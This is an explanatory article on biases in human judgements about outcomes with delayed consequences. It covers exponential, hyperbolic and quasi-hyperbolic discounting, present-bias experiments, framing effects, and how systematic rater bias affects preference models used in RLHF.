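# Biases in human preference judgements about outcomes with delayed consequences

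## What does it mean to misjudge a delayed outcome?

People often have to judge which of two outcomes is better when much of what makes them good or bad will happen later. Economists call such decisions intertemporal choices and have studied them since the Scottish economist John Rae wrote about them in 1834. Psychologists later began studying them too, and both fields have documented many ways in which these judgements shift with delay or wording. Showing that a judgement shifts is fairly easy, but it is harder to show that the judgement is wrong, because people can have good as well as bad reasons for caring more about what comes soon.

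A patient with chronic back pain can choose between two drugs. Drug A works well and is pleasant to take, but after about a year it makes the joints ache. Drug B relieves less of the pain and has no later effects. The aching joints are a *delayed consequence*, an effect that occurs some time after a person chooses or judges an option. If the patient says that A is better than B, that is a *pairwise preference judgement*, and the patient is the *rater*. Raters may also judge on behalf of others, as do doctors, voters and the people whose comparisons train AI systems. The patient makes a *foresight judgement* when comparing the drugs before the aches begin, and a *hindsight judgement* after seeing the aches, in life or in a simulation. Experimenters usually simplify the problem to a choice between a smaller sum of money that comes earlier (the *sooner-smaller* option) and a larger sum that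 comes later (the *later-larger* option).

### Forecasting, weighting, comparing

The patient has to forecast what each drug will do and how that will feel, decide how much an ache next year should count against relief today, and then compare the two drugs and choose one. Few people work through these three steps in order, but separating them is useful because each can fail by itself.

A *forecast error* is a mistake about what the delayed effects will be or how they will feel. For example, a patient expects a twinge but gets an ache that spoils every walk. In a *weighting error*, the patient foresees the ache correctly but gives it a weight that they would not endorse on reflection, or that a known payoff rule shows to be wrong. In a *format effect*, the way the options are described or laid out changes the answer to a comparison, though the outcomes stay the same.

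Older economists did not always distinguish between forecasting and weighting. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) quotes Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who in 1889 explained impatience by our incomplete picture of our own future wants. That is a forecast error, but it leads people to the same choices as giving the future a low weight would.

### The discounted sum

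The standard way to write down the first two steps is a sum:

U = Σ D(t)·u(t)

Here t is the number of periods from now, say months, and u(t), which comes from forecasting, is how good or bad the option is for the person in period t, with harms as negative numbers. The weighting is given by D(t), the *discount function*, which is the weight of an outcome t periods away, with D(0) = 1 for the present. Σ adds up the weighted values over all periods, and U is the total value of the option as seen from today.

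Paul Samuelson introduced the classical version, *exponential discounting*, in 1937. In it D(t) = δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, so an outcome loses the same proportion of its weight with each further month of delay. The relative weight of two dates therefore depends only on the gap between them. An outcome in month 13 counts δ times as much as one in month 12, and this will still be true when month 12 arrives. Other shapes of D(t) lack this property and allow preferences to reverse as the outcomes come closer.

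Samuelson's aim was to measure utility on a unique scale, and discounting future income was a step towards that, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and denied that the formula had any connection with welfare. Economists adopted it anyway, both to describe behaviour and to prescribe it. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) lists three strong assumptions behind the formula: the weight on an outcome depends only on its delay, the value of a given experience does not change with the date, and the total is a plain sum. The third assumption rules out caring about the pattern over time, such as wanting the best part last.

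Suppose drug A adds 10 points of comfort this month but causes an ache that takes away 8 points in twelve months, while drug B adds 4 points this month and has no later effect. A patient who counts all months equally values A at 10 − 8 = 2 and B at 4, and so prefers B. A patient with δ = 0.95 gives the ache a weight of 0.95^12, or about 0.54, which makes A worth about 10 − 4.32 = 5.68, and so prefers A. The two drugs are equally attractive when D(12) = 0.75, which corresponds to a discount of about 2.4 percent a month, and a patient who discounts more steeply than that prefers A.

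A second patient does not discount at all but expects to lose 5 points to the ache instead of 8. Drug A then comes to 5 and again beats B. Both patients choose A, so their choices alone don't show which of them misjudged the ache and which gave it less weight. An experimenter who assumes that patients forecast correctly will attribute the second patient's mistake entirely to impatience.

### Good reasons to prefer the earlier outcome

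A low D(t) is not in itself a bias, because many reasons for caring less about the future are sensible. Frederick and colleagues use *time discounting* for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and reserve *time preference* for preferring welfare sooner simply because it is sooner.

The most obvious reason to prefer money sooner is that it can earn interest. Someone who prefers $100 now to $200 in ten years may be planning to invest the $100, which will grow to more than $200 by then if it returns more than about 7.2 percent a year. Inflation is another reason, since a dollar will buy less later.

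The later outcome may also never arrive. If a promised reward has a 1 percent chance of falling through each month, even a person with no impatience should weight a reward due in t months by 0.99^t, which is exponential discounting. Harms can be discounted for the same reason. A patient with a 30 percent chance of dying within the year should give next year's ache a weight of at most 0.70, and drug A is the right choice whenever that weight is below 0.75. In an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma that Frederick and colleagues describe, 82 percent of respondents preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When each payment had only a 50 percent chance of being made, 39 percent preferred the earlier one. Much of the immediate sum's appeal seems to have been its certainty.

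People's needs also change over time. $100 is more useful now than in a year to a student who is short of cash this week, or to anyone who expects to be richer later. Our patient may have a newborn to carry this winter and a quiet year after that.

These reasons make it hard to infer a discount rate from people's choices. Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil asked people what later payment would make up for a delay, and the answers implied rates of between 9 and 60 percent a year. But the payments in the scenario came from a "financially solid" institute that was temporarily short of funds, and the respondents had lived through three-digit inflation. Frederick and colleagues think risk, inflation, interest and expected wealth could entirely explain the answers. Cohen and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that people rarely consume money on the day they receive it, so choosing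 when to be paid is different from choosing when to have an experience. More than 60 percent of the 222 empirical papers they surveyed nevertheless rely on dated payments.

Once all this is out of the way, a bare preference for earlier welfare may remain, and ethicists disagree about whether that is irrational.

### The noisy comparison

Ask the same patient again next Tuesday and the answer may be different. The usual model of the third step allows for this by giving a probability instead of a verdict:

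P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(V_A − V_B))

V_A and V_B are the values that the rater attaches to the two options, here the discounted sums for the two drugs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and gives one half when the two values are equal. The number β measures how consistently the rater picks the option with the higher value. At β = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows the probability of picking the higher-valued one approaches 1. For the patient who discounts by 5 percent a month, V_A exceeds V_B by 1.68. That patient picks A about 84 percent of the time if β = 1, and about 58 percent of the time if β = 0.2.

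When β is fixed at 1, this is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling, the step in AI training that turns comparisons into scores. The general form is called Boltzmann-rational choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from the idea of a person who settles for good enough. The formula follows if we assume that someone comes, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and otherwise assume as little as possible. A wider margin gives a lower β. Random-utility models, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions as common in marketing research, are an alternative in which the person always picks the option with the highest value, but the values themselves vary randomly.

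The formula depends only on the product of β and the value gap, so a careful rater who sees a small difference can produce the same data as a careless rater who sees a large one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β from choices therefore requires knowing some reward in advance.

For delayed consequences, the important limit is that random noise cannot explain why most raters would pick the worse drug. Drug B is better by 2 points on the undiscounted count, and with β = 1 a rater who saw this would still pick A about 12 percent of the time. Lowering β raises that share towards 50 percent but never past it, so if most raters pick A, something has changed the values themselves. (Letting β go negative, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does for crowdworkers, can raise the share past 50 percent, but a negative β describes somebody who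 tends to choose the option they themselves value less.) *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of AI systems to produce what human raters prefer. Using a fixed β amounts to assuming that errors are random, while raters who neglect longer-term consequences err in one direction.

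However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy model with a fitted β approximates many systematic biases well enough to improve a machine's inferences about people's goals. Presumably, it does this by making the machine less confident. For a single pair of drugs, a lower β weakens the wrong conclusion but cannot reverse it.

### Four tests of a distorted judgement

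A critic who calls the patient's choice distorted needs a standard other than the critic's own discount rate. Four are in use.

One test is whether the judgement reverses simply because time has passed. Someone who today prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the 30 days are up, has made two judgements about the same pair that cannot both be right. Most experimenters ask about a near pair and a far pair on the same day and infer the reversal from the difference. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) instead tested the same people twice. Students in Vancouver chose between $100 and a similar sum a week later, both for payments starting immediately and for payments starting in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again. Of 117 students, 48 percent kept exactly to their earlier choice, or 60 percent if differences of a dollar are ignored. The one-day method would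 have misclassified some of the students, since 25 treated the near and far pairs alike in the first session but later changed their minds, and 15 treated them differently but kept to their plan.

Even a real reversal may not be a mistake. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment on one of the lists, and all but four of them answered the question about an immediate payment differently in the two sessions. Halevy reads this as a sign that they sometimes needed cash. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz describes a person who likes wine now and then, but not daily. This person may want a glass today and none in ten days, because they will have wine on the ninth day. When the tenth day comes, they no longer want wine "today", but only the context has changed. The test also cannot show which of two conflicting judgements is mistaken, and a patient who consistently discounts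 by half every month passes it, as does one who consistently underrates the ache.

A judgement is also suspect if it changes because of an irrelevant change in how the outcomes are described. George Loewenstein found that people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it now, while people who expected it now demanded $126 to wait a year. Both groups were pricing the same year of use, so at least one of the prices depends on something other than the outcomes. The result doesn't show which price is right, or whether either is. Someone also has to decide whether the description is irrelevant, since a person who was counting on having the recorder this week may already have made plans for it.

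The third standard is a known payoff. Somebody with savings at 4 percent interest who takes $100 today over $150 in a year ends the year with $104 instead of $150. We can see the loss without knowing the person's tastes. Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman tested a subtler case, comparing a job whose pay falls from $27,000 in the first year to $23,000 in the fifth with one whose pay rises from $23,000 to $27,000. Both jobs pay the same total, but money received earlier can earn interest. At 5 percent, a worker on the falling wage could save the surplus of the first two years, spend exactly as much each year as the worker on the rising wage, and have about $1,080 left at the end. Respondents still preferred the rising wage after the researchers explained that the falling one allows more spending in every year.

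This is the strictest and narrowest of the four tests. It applies only to outcomes that people can trade at a known rate, which excludes outcomes such as a month without pain. It can show that a choice costs money, but not why the person made it. Frederick and colleagues suggest that respondents may have doubted their ability to save or disliked what a falling wage seems to signify, and either reason could justify the choice.

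The last standard is the rater's own view when better informed. Gilboa's *Questions in Decision Theory* takes a similar definition of rationality from his earlier work with David Schmeidler, in which a person's behaviour is rational if they do not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. This standard is based on people's own values, and it is the only one of the four that could apply directly to the patient's choice of drug. The result depends heavily on what "better informed" means. A patient who drops drug A after learning how bad the aches usually are has corrected a forecast, but one who regrets taking it after a one-in-a-thousand reaction has had bad luck, and the original judgement may have been sound.

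Evidence that people correct themselves comes mostly from choices about risk, where there is no delay. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked subjects which principles of choice they wanted to follow, gave them lotteries in which they might break those principles, and then let them reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the principles. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) cites experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which participants often stood by choices that broke a principle. It also cites critics who suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design makes the principles look more binding than people find them.

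The evidence suggests that people stand by their judgements about delayed outcomes. People commonly discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which conflicts with Samuelson's discounting formula. If they considered this a mistake, their discount rates for $10 and $1,000 should become more similar when they judge the two sums in close succession. Shane Frederick and Daniel Read found that the rates moved further apart.

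## Why do preferences reverse as outcomes come closer?

Under exponential discounting, a person who today prefers $100 in 90 days to $60 in 60 days will still prefer the $100 when the $60 falls due. Many people instead plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. Economists call this reversal *time inconsistency*.

### Three discount functions

Robert Strotz worked out in 1955 which discount functions avoid it. Suppose that a person uses the same function D every day, always counting delay from the present. Seen from today, an outcome on day t + s counts D(t + s)/D(t) times as much as an equal outcome on day t. Once day t arrives, the earlier outcome is immediate and the later one is s days away, so the ratio is D(s)/D(0), which is just D(s). The person will never change their mind about any pair of outcomes if the two ratios are always equal, which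 requires

D(t + s) = D(t)·D(s)

for every t and s. A delay of two days must then have the weight D(1)², a delay of three days D(1)³, and so on. This is Samuelson's δ^t, with δ = D(1). For any other function there is some pair of outcomes on which the person will switch.

Psychologists have mostly preferred a hyperbola:

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, V is its value to the person now, D is the delay (not the discount function), and k is the person's sensitivity to delay. If k is 0.05 per day, the first day of waiting reduces a reward's value by almost 5 percent, but extending a 60-day wait by a day reduces the remaining value by only about 1.2 percent.

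If this person can have $60 today or $100 in 30 days, they take the $60, because the $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.05 × 30) = $40 to them now. If both payments are 60 days further away, the $60 is worth 60/4 = $15 now and the $100 is worth 100/5.5, or about $18.20, so they prefer the $100. They keep preferring it for the next 35 days. When the $60 is 25 days away, both payments are worth about $26.70 to them, and after that they prefer the $60.

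Economists usually use a simpler function, in which an immediate outcome keeps its full weight and an outcome t periods away has the weight βδ^t. The δ is Samuelson's, and β reduces the weight of all delayed outcomes by the same proportion. This β is unrelated to the one that measured how consistently a rater chooses. *Present bias* means that β is below 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this *quasi-hyperbolic* function in 1968 for a model of saving by successive generations, and David Laibson applied it in 1997 to one person's saving over a lifetime. Laibson's savers know that they will be tempted later, so they value assets that are hard to sell, which keep the money out of their reach.

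The table gives the value today of the two sums under each function.

| Discount function | $60 now or $100 in 30 days | $60 in 60 days or $100 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 a day | 60 against 40.1 | 9.6 against 6.4 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 a day | 60 against 40 | 15 against 18.2 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 60 against 50 | 30 against 50 |

The exponential discounter values the $60 at one and a half times the $100 in both columns. The hyperbolic discounter switches 25 days before the $60 is due, and the quasi-hyperbolic one switches only on the day itself. In 1983, George Ainslie and Varda Haendel found some switches that, of the three models, only the hyperbolic one predicts. Some of their subjects preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine months, but would not choose $50 in 12 months over $100 in 18. Neither pair contains an immediate reward, so β cancels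 out and cannot explain the change.

### How researchers found the pattern

The first recorded preference reversals come from animals. In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice, in which a bird could either face the same two options later or commit to the larger reward. The birds committed to the larger reward when this choice came well before the food, but when it came just before, they kept both options open and then took the smaller one. Ainslie reported a similar result in 1974. Most of his ten pigeons pecked a key for a small immediate reward on more than 95 percent of trials, although waiting would have earned them a larger one. Three of them learned to peck a different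 key beforehand, which prevented the first key from becoming available.

The chance to invest money and the effect of inflation give people sensible reasons to want it sooner, but these reasons cannot explain the pigeons' behaviour. However, the pigeons' delays lasted seconds, and a person comparing sums of money months apart may decide in a quite different way.

In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now. The typical answers were $30 in three months, $60 in a year and $100 in three years, which correspond to annual interest rates of 277, 139 and 63 percent with continuous compounding. An exponential discounter would give the same rate each time. A hyperbola fits better but not perfectly, because the k implied by the answers falls from 4 a year at three months to 3 at one year and 1.9 at three years. Some of this remaining decline may come from the rising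 amounts, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Some researchers also suspect that people who give such answers are miscalculating compound interest.

Falling discount rates do not by themselves show that anyone's preferences reverse. All of Thaler's delays begin today, so the longer delays are also longer intervals, and Daniel Read argued in 2001 that people discount a period more heavily when it is divided into shorter pieces. *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence* (Basile and Toplak, 2015) has the same limit. In that study, 99 university students each made 100 hypothetical choices, with delays from one month to 25 years. A hyperbola explained their answers better than an exponential curve did, but every choice was between an immediate sum and a later one.

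A better test changes both delays by the same amount. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes a 1994 experiment in which Leonard Green and colleagues did this. They offered subjects $20 now or $50 in three months, then $20 in a week or $50 in three months and a week, and so on. With enough added delay, subjects consistently switched from the smaller reward to the larger. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995) reports an experiment that shortened both delays instead, and 34 of its 36 subjects switched from the later, larger reward to the sooner, smaller one. But the experimenters were varying the delays in search of a switch, so nearly everyone may reverse on some pair of rewards without doing so often.

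### How many people reverse

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) questioned 13,629 people in 61 countries that hold about 76 percent of the world's population. Each person first chose between receiving about a tenth of their country's average monthly household income immediately and receiving 10 percent more in a year ($500 or $550 for Americans). Later questions changed the amounts, replaced gains with payments, or delayed both dates by a year. People counted as present-biased if they took the smaller sum when it was immediate but chose to wait for the larger one when both were delayed by another year.

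The researchers found such reversals in every country, though not in most people. Of the respondents, 54 percent showed at least one of five departures from the standard discounting model. Among the four main departures, the least common was discounting large sums less than small ones, at 13.8 percent, and the most common was discounting gains more than losses, at 40.1 percent. Present bias fell in between. The fifth, Read's effect of dividing up an interval, appeared in 10.7 percent under a stricter criterion. Differences between countries explained only about 8 percent of the variation in present bias.

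People in poorer countries were more inclined to take the money now, but present bias was slightly more common in richer countries and rarer where inflation was high. These findings are compatible because someone who always takes the immediate sum never reverses. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that financial hardship can make choices more consistent in this way. We therefore cannot infer a population's patience from its rate of reversals.

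The survey was broad, but its choices were hypothetical, and each person answered only a few questions about each effect, all in one sitting. The researchers also discarded nearly half of the original 25,877 responses, mostly because people had failed an attention check, rushed or left the survey unfinished.

### How strong the bias is

Economists measure the strength of present bias by estimating β, which equals 1 when there is no bias. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles. In a convex time budget, subjects divide a sum of money or a quantity of work between an earlier and a later date, at several rates of exchange, instead of picking one of two rewards. About 77 percent of the estimates were below 1. The average was 0.95 after adjusting for multiple estimates from the same study. It was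 0.88 for unpleasant work and 0.98 for money alone, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

A β of 0.95 is a mild bias. If δ is close to 1, a person with this β who plans to wait for $100 will switch to a smaller immediate sum only if that sum is between $95 and $100, so they would not switch for $60. With a β of 0.88, the range starts at $88, so preferences still reverse only when the two sums are fairly close.

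The patient with back pain prefers drug A, with its delayed ache, only if an ache in a year has less than 75 percent of the weight of relief today. With β = 0.88 and no other discounting, the patient would still choose drug B, so the preference would not reverse here either. With β = 0.7, drug A is worth 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 and drug B is worth 4 if treatment starts today, so the patient prefers drug A. If treatment starts next month, the same patient prefers drug B, because β then reduces the relief and the ache by the same proportion.

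Even the modest averages may overstate present bias. Imai and colleagues found that less precise estimates tended to show more of it, a pattern that would arise if researchers or journals had held back imprecise results that pointed the other way. The pattern was stronger for work, on which there were only nine studies. One statistical correction raised the average β for work to 0.99, which is practically no bias. Two others gave 0.90 and 0.93, and Imai and colleagues favour a value in that range. Results also varied widely between studies. For example, subjects in laboratories appeared more present-biased than those in field experiments.

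### Money and work

Choices about money are a poor test of present bias because people can borrow and save. Someone who can borrow at 8 percent and save at 3 percent should accept a delay that pays 10 percent and refuse one that pays 2 percent, however impatient they are, so their choices reflect the interest rates available to them. Choices about when to do a task, such as typing, avoid this problem because people can't save or borrow effort through a bank.

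*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) compared the same people's choices about money and about work. Over seven weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and played short games of Tetris, in tasks that took just under a minute each. In week 1 they divided the tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at various rates that set how much work in week 3 would replace each task they postponed. In week 2, with the first batch due that day, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then picked one of all these decisions at random, and the students had to carry it out. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7, so postponing work did not change their pay.

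The 80 students in the main analysis gave themselves an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2 when they chose a week ahead, and 24.1 when they chose on the day. That 9 percent drop amounts to putting off about two minutes of work. The estimate of β was 0.89 for tasks. It was 0.97 for money, which 75 of the same students divided between dates, or 0.99 when the researchers used only the three-week delays.

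Two minutes is not much, but some students seem to have been aware of the tendency. In week 4 the experimenters offered them a chance to make their earlier decisions more likely to count than their later ones. When the offer was free, 59 percent accepted, and students who had shown present bias were more likely to accept. Demand disappeared when students had to pay for it.

Older experiments with money had found more reversals. Augenblick and colleagues cite one by Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger in which about 45 percent of subjects were inconsistent, and 80 percent of the inconsistencies favoured the present. One possible reason is that subjects did not trust the experimenters to pay them later. Thaler had raised this concern in 1981, asking, "Would subjects believe they would get paid in five years?" When later experimenters made delayed payments as reliable and as easy to collect as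 immediate ones, the average bias towards the present almost vanished.

Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, point to another possible reason why present bias vanished. Many experimenters had delayed even the "immediate" payment by a few hours so that all payments were equally easy to collect, and money that arrives this evening may not feel immediate. Imai and colleagues found some support for this in the pooled data, where β was about 0.03 to 0.05 lower when subjects had the money by the end of the session than when they had it by the end of the day. But Augenblick and colleagues paid in cash on the spot and still found hardly any bias.

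Newer research has also found the contrast between money and work. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ran a three-day online experiment in which participants chose how many transcription jobs to do on each day at various wages. All the pay arrived on the third day, so the researchers could vary separately whether the work was immediate and whether the pay was. Participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one (they had expected a gap of 10 percent). The estimates of β were between 0.70 and 0.79 for work and between 0.95 and 1.09 for money. For money, 41 of the 80 participants leaned towards the present and 39 leaned away from it.

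These effects for work are stronger than those in the older studies, but the sample is small and selective. Cerrone and colleagues excluded, among others, the participants who most often chose less work for later days than for earlier ones. That pattern is the opposite of present bias, so excluding these people probably lowered the estimate of β.

The usual experiments may also understate the bias. Experimenters typically enforce only one decision out of many, so a student who agrees to work now will probably not have to. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect. If this holds up, averages around 0.9 describe how people respond to a small chance of immediate work, whereas most choices outside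 the laboratory are more likely to take effect.

### Delay and the passage of time

The usual test for reversals, in which people make all their choices on one day, can misclassify them. Suppose that on 1 March a person chooses between $60 now and $100 in 30 days, and also between $60 on 30 April and $100 on 30 May. On 30 April, they make the second choice again.

Halevy distinguishes three properties that such a person's preferences may have:

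- They are *stationary* if both answers on 1 March favour the same option, the smaller sum or the larger.
- They are *time consistent* if the person makes the same choice between the April and May payments on both dates.
- They are *time invariant* if the person answers "now or in 30 days" in the same way on 1 March and on 30 April.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. An experimenter who asks questions only on 1 March tests stationarity, and has to assume time invariance to conclude that the person will switch in April. Strotz's argument for exponential discounting also assumes time invariance, since the person in it uses the same discount function every day. Schwarz accepts that time consistency has some appeal as a standard for preferences, but sees none in stationarity.

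The assumption often fails in practice. About half of the people who changed their minds in Halevy's experiments had stationary preferences. No discount function that depends only on delay, whether hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic, can explain their behaviour. Either their tastes or circumstances changed between the two sessions, or they chose partly at random. Halevy argues that the results challenge the view that present bias is the main source of inconsistency.

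People can also discount hyperbolically without ever changing their minds. A known, constant risk that a reward will fall through leads to exponential discounting. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if the person does not know the risk, and their beliefs about the daily risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward is still available after t days is exactly 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, this person prefers $60 now to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 in 90 days to $60 in 60 days. An experimenter would record a reversal. But if both offers are still available 60 days later, the person has learned that the risk is probably low. Waiting another 30 days now leaves the $100 with 4/5.5, or 73 percent, of its value, compared with 40 percent on the first day, so they still choose to wait.

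Researchers can avoid the problem by following people over time, as Augenblick and colleagues did with the Greek letters. Even then, people may learn something between the two decisions. A student who puts off the transcription may have discovered that today is busy. Cerrone and colleagues cite Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky (2026), who show that when people revise an earlier choice between two dates, the same answers can fit several assumptions about what they learned in the meantime. Ordinary surprises should mostly cancel out across 80 students, since some will find that they have more time than they expected, but not if students regularly overestimate how free they will be next week. In that case, the 9 percent would come at least partly from a forecast error, and β would reflect optimism as well as impatience.

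## How does the way a comparison is put change the answer?

Preferences can reverse when both outcomes move in time, but they can also change when the dates stay fixed and only the question is put differently. People told the date of a payment, for example, seem more patient than people told how many months away it is. Economists long treated such results as separate exceptions to discounting models. Some psychologists now explain many of them together by proposing that people compare two options feature by feature, without working out a discounted value for either.

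### Large and small sums, gains and losses

Thaler's subjects typically wanted $60 to wait a year instead of taking $15 now, $350 instead of $250, and $4,000 instead of $3,000. These answers correspond to annual interest rates of 139, 34 and 29 percent, so the rate fell as the amount rose. Scholten and Read (2010), in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, call this *amount effect* probably the most robust anomaly in the field.

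Changing the amount changes the outcomes, so the effect of amount is not purely a format effect. Someone may reasonably decide that a few dollars are not worth a year of remembering to collect them. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (2025) derives the effect from maximising reward per unit of time. Waiting means giving up whatever else a person could have earned in that time, and that loss is larger relative to a small reward. But this explanation suits a foraging animal better than a person expecting a cheque, who can earn other money while waiting.

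Wording accounts for part of the magnitude effect. An extra 10 percent is $1.50 on $15 and $300 on $3,000, and people who look at the dollars may find only the $300 worth a wait. If so, stressing percentages should make the two cases look more alike. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* (2022) reports that it does, for both gains and losses.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The effect was the least common of the four main anomalies in Ruggeri and colleagues' 61-country survey, which compared low stakes with stakes ten times higher. But the low stakes were already about $500 for Americans, and in Thaler's data discount rates fell almost entirely between $15 and $250. A representative sample of Danish adults also showed a much weaker effect than earlier studies had found, and none when both payments were delayed.

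People usually discount future losses less than future gains, which is called the *sign effect*. Frederick and colleagues describe a study by Loewenstein in which people, on average, found receiving $10 immediately as good as receiving $21 in a year, but losing $10 immediately as bad as losing $15 in a year. For $100, the equivalents were $157 for gains and $133 for losses. The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Paying an extra $5 later bothers people more than receiving an extra $5 later pleases them, so a small surcharge is enough to make them pay now.

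The sign effect was the most common anomaly in 49 of Ruggeri's 61 countries, but an average discount rate for losses can be misleading. Scholten, Walters and colleagues (*The Unified Tradeoff Model*, 2024) point out that most researchers assumed everyone would rather pay later, and so never asked whether people would pay $100 today to avoid paying $100 or less in a year. When David Hardisty and colleagues offered such choices in 2013, many people chose to pay sooner, even when it cost them more. The average discount rate was negative for small losses and became positive only as the sums grew. An average near zero may therefore mix people who want to postpone a bill with people who want to get it over with, without describing either group.

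Scholten and colleagues account for both groups by adding a reaction to having to wait at all, which is the same however long the wait is. This reaction always favours the earlier date for gains, but it can favour either date for losses, as with a medical examination that one patient is glad to put off until next month and another would rather get over with.

### Putting off and bringing forward

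Loewenstein's respondents demanded more than twice as much to wait an extra year for a video recorder as others would pay to get one a year early. Loss aversion is the traditional explanation here too. People come to count on what they expect, so a delay feels like a loss and early delivery like a gain.

In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) proposed a more detailed explanation, *query theory*. According to this theory, people decide whether to wait by asking themselves for reasons to have the thing now and reasons to have it later. They start with reasons for the option they already expect, which makes reasons for the other option harder to recall.

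In one experiment, half of 176 online volunteers were told to expect a $50 gift certificate that day and said how much more it would have to be worth for them to wait three months. The others were told to expect $75 in three months and said how much less they would accept that day. One participant would receive a real certificate. Those asked about waiting valued a dollar due in a year at 34 cents today, while those asked about getting the certificate sooner valued it at 57 cents. At these rates, someone in the first group would want about $65 in three months in place of $50 today, and someone in the second would accept about $65 today in place of $75 in three months.

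The volunteers also wrote down their thoughts before answering. In the waiting group, 39 percent of the thoughts favoured having the certificate now, compared with 28 percent in the other group, and those thoughts tended to come earlier in the list. This fits query theory, but people might also list thoughts that justify a choice they have already made.

A second experiment, with 112 volunteers, therefore controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. When people first listed reasons for the option they expected, the gap reappeared, at 28 cents against 63. When they first listed reasons for the alternative, the difference between 41 and 48 cents was no longer statistically significant. With only about 60 people in that comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller gap.

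The asymmetry is reversed for payments. Scholten and Read report in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* that people discount a bill less when they consider putting it off than when they consider paying it early. Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, again eliminated the differences for both gains and losses by reversing the order of the reasons. Ruggeri and colleagues found the asymmetry in every country they studied, using a simpler test that counted people who would take $500 now rather than wait a year for an additional $50, but would wait a year for $550 rather than lose $50 to get the money now.

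### Dates, lengths and pieces of time

In 2005, Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and colleagues described each payment either by the length of the delay, such as "in six months", or by its calendar date. People discounted the dated payments less, and the hyperbolic pattern largely disappeared. Scholten and Read found a similar divide in the wider literature. Most studies that describe delays by their length find that adding the same delay to both options makes people more patient, while most that use dates do not. Some of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting may therefore depend on describing delays by their length.

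One plausible reason is that people pay more attention to the wait when it is stated, as in "in six months", than when they have to calculate it from a date like "on 17 October", which many may not do. Eye-tracking studies in the review *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) support this kind of account, since the features people look at for longer have more influence on their choices.

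Dividing a delay into parts also matters. Frederick and colleagues describe how Read measured discounting over two years in 2001, and separately over each of the three eight-month periods within them. The discounting over the three periods, multiplied together, came to more than the discounting over the whole. This is called *subadditivity*, and no discount function can produce it. Under any function D, the three periods together reduce an outcome's weight to

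D(8)/D(0) × D(16)/D(8) × D(24)/D(16) = D(24)/D(0)

which is exactly the weight over the undivided two years. Read also found roughly the same discount rate in all three periods, although a hyperbolic discounter would have had the highest rate in the first.

Scholten and Read found the effect in simple choices. Of 196 people, 60 percent preferred $100 in 19 months to $118 in 22 months, but only 38 percent preferred $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22 months. In both choices, waiting earns $18 for every three months. Under exponential or hyperbolic discounting, a person who refuses $18 to wait from month 19 to month 22 should also refuse $18 to wait from month 16 to month 19. Since a second $18 is normally worth no more than the first, they should also refuse $36 for the full six months, but many people accepted it.

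In the 61-country survey, which used a stricter criterion, the share of people showing subadditivity ranged from 2.7 percent in Lebanon to 20.7 percent in New Zealand.

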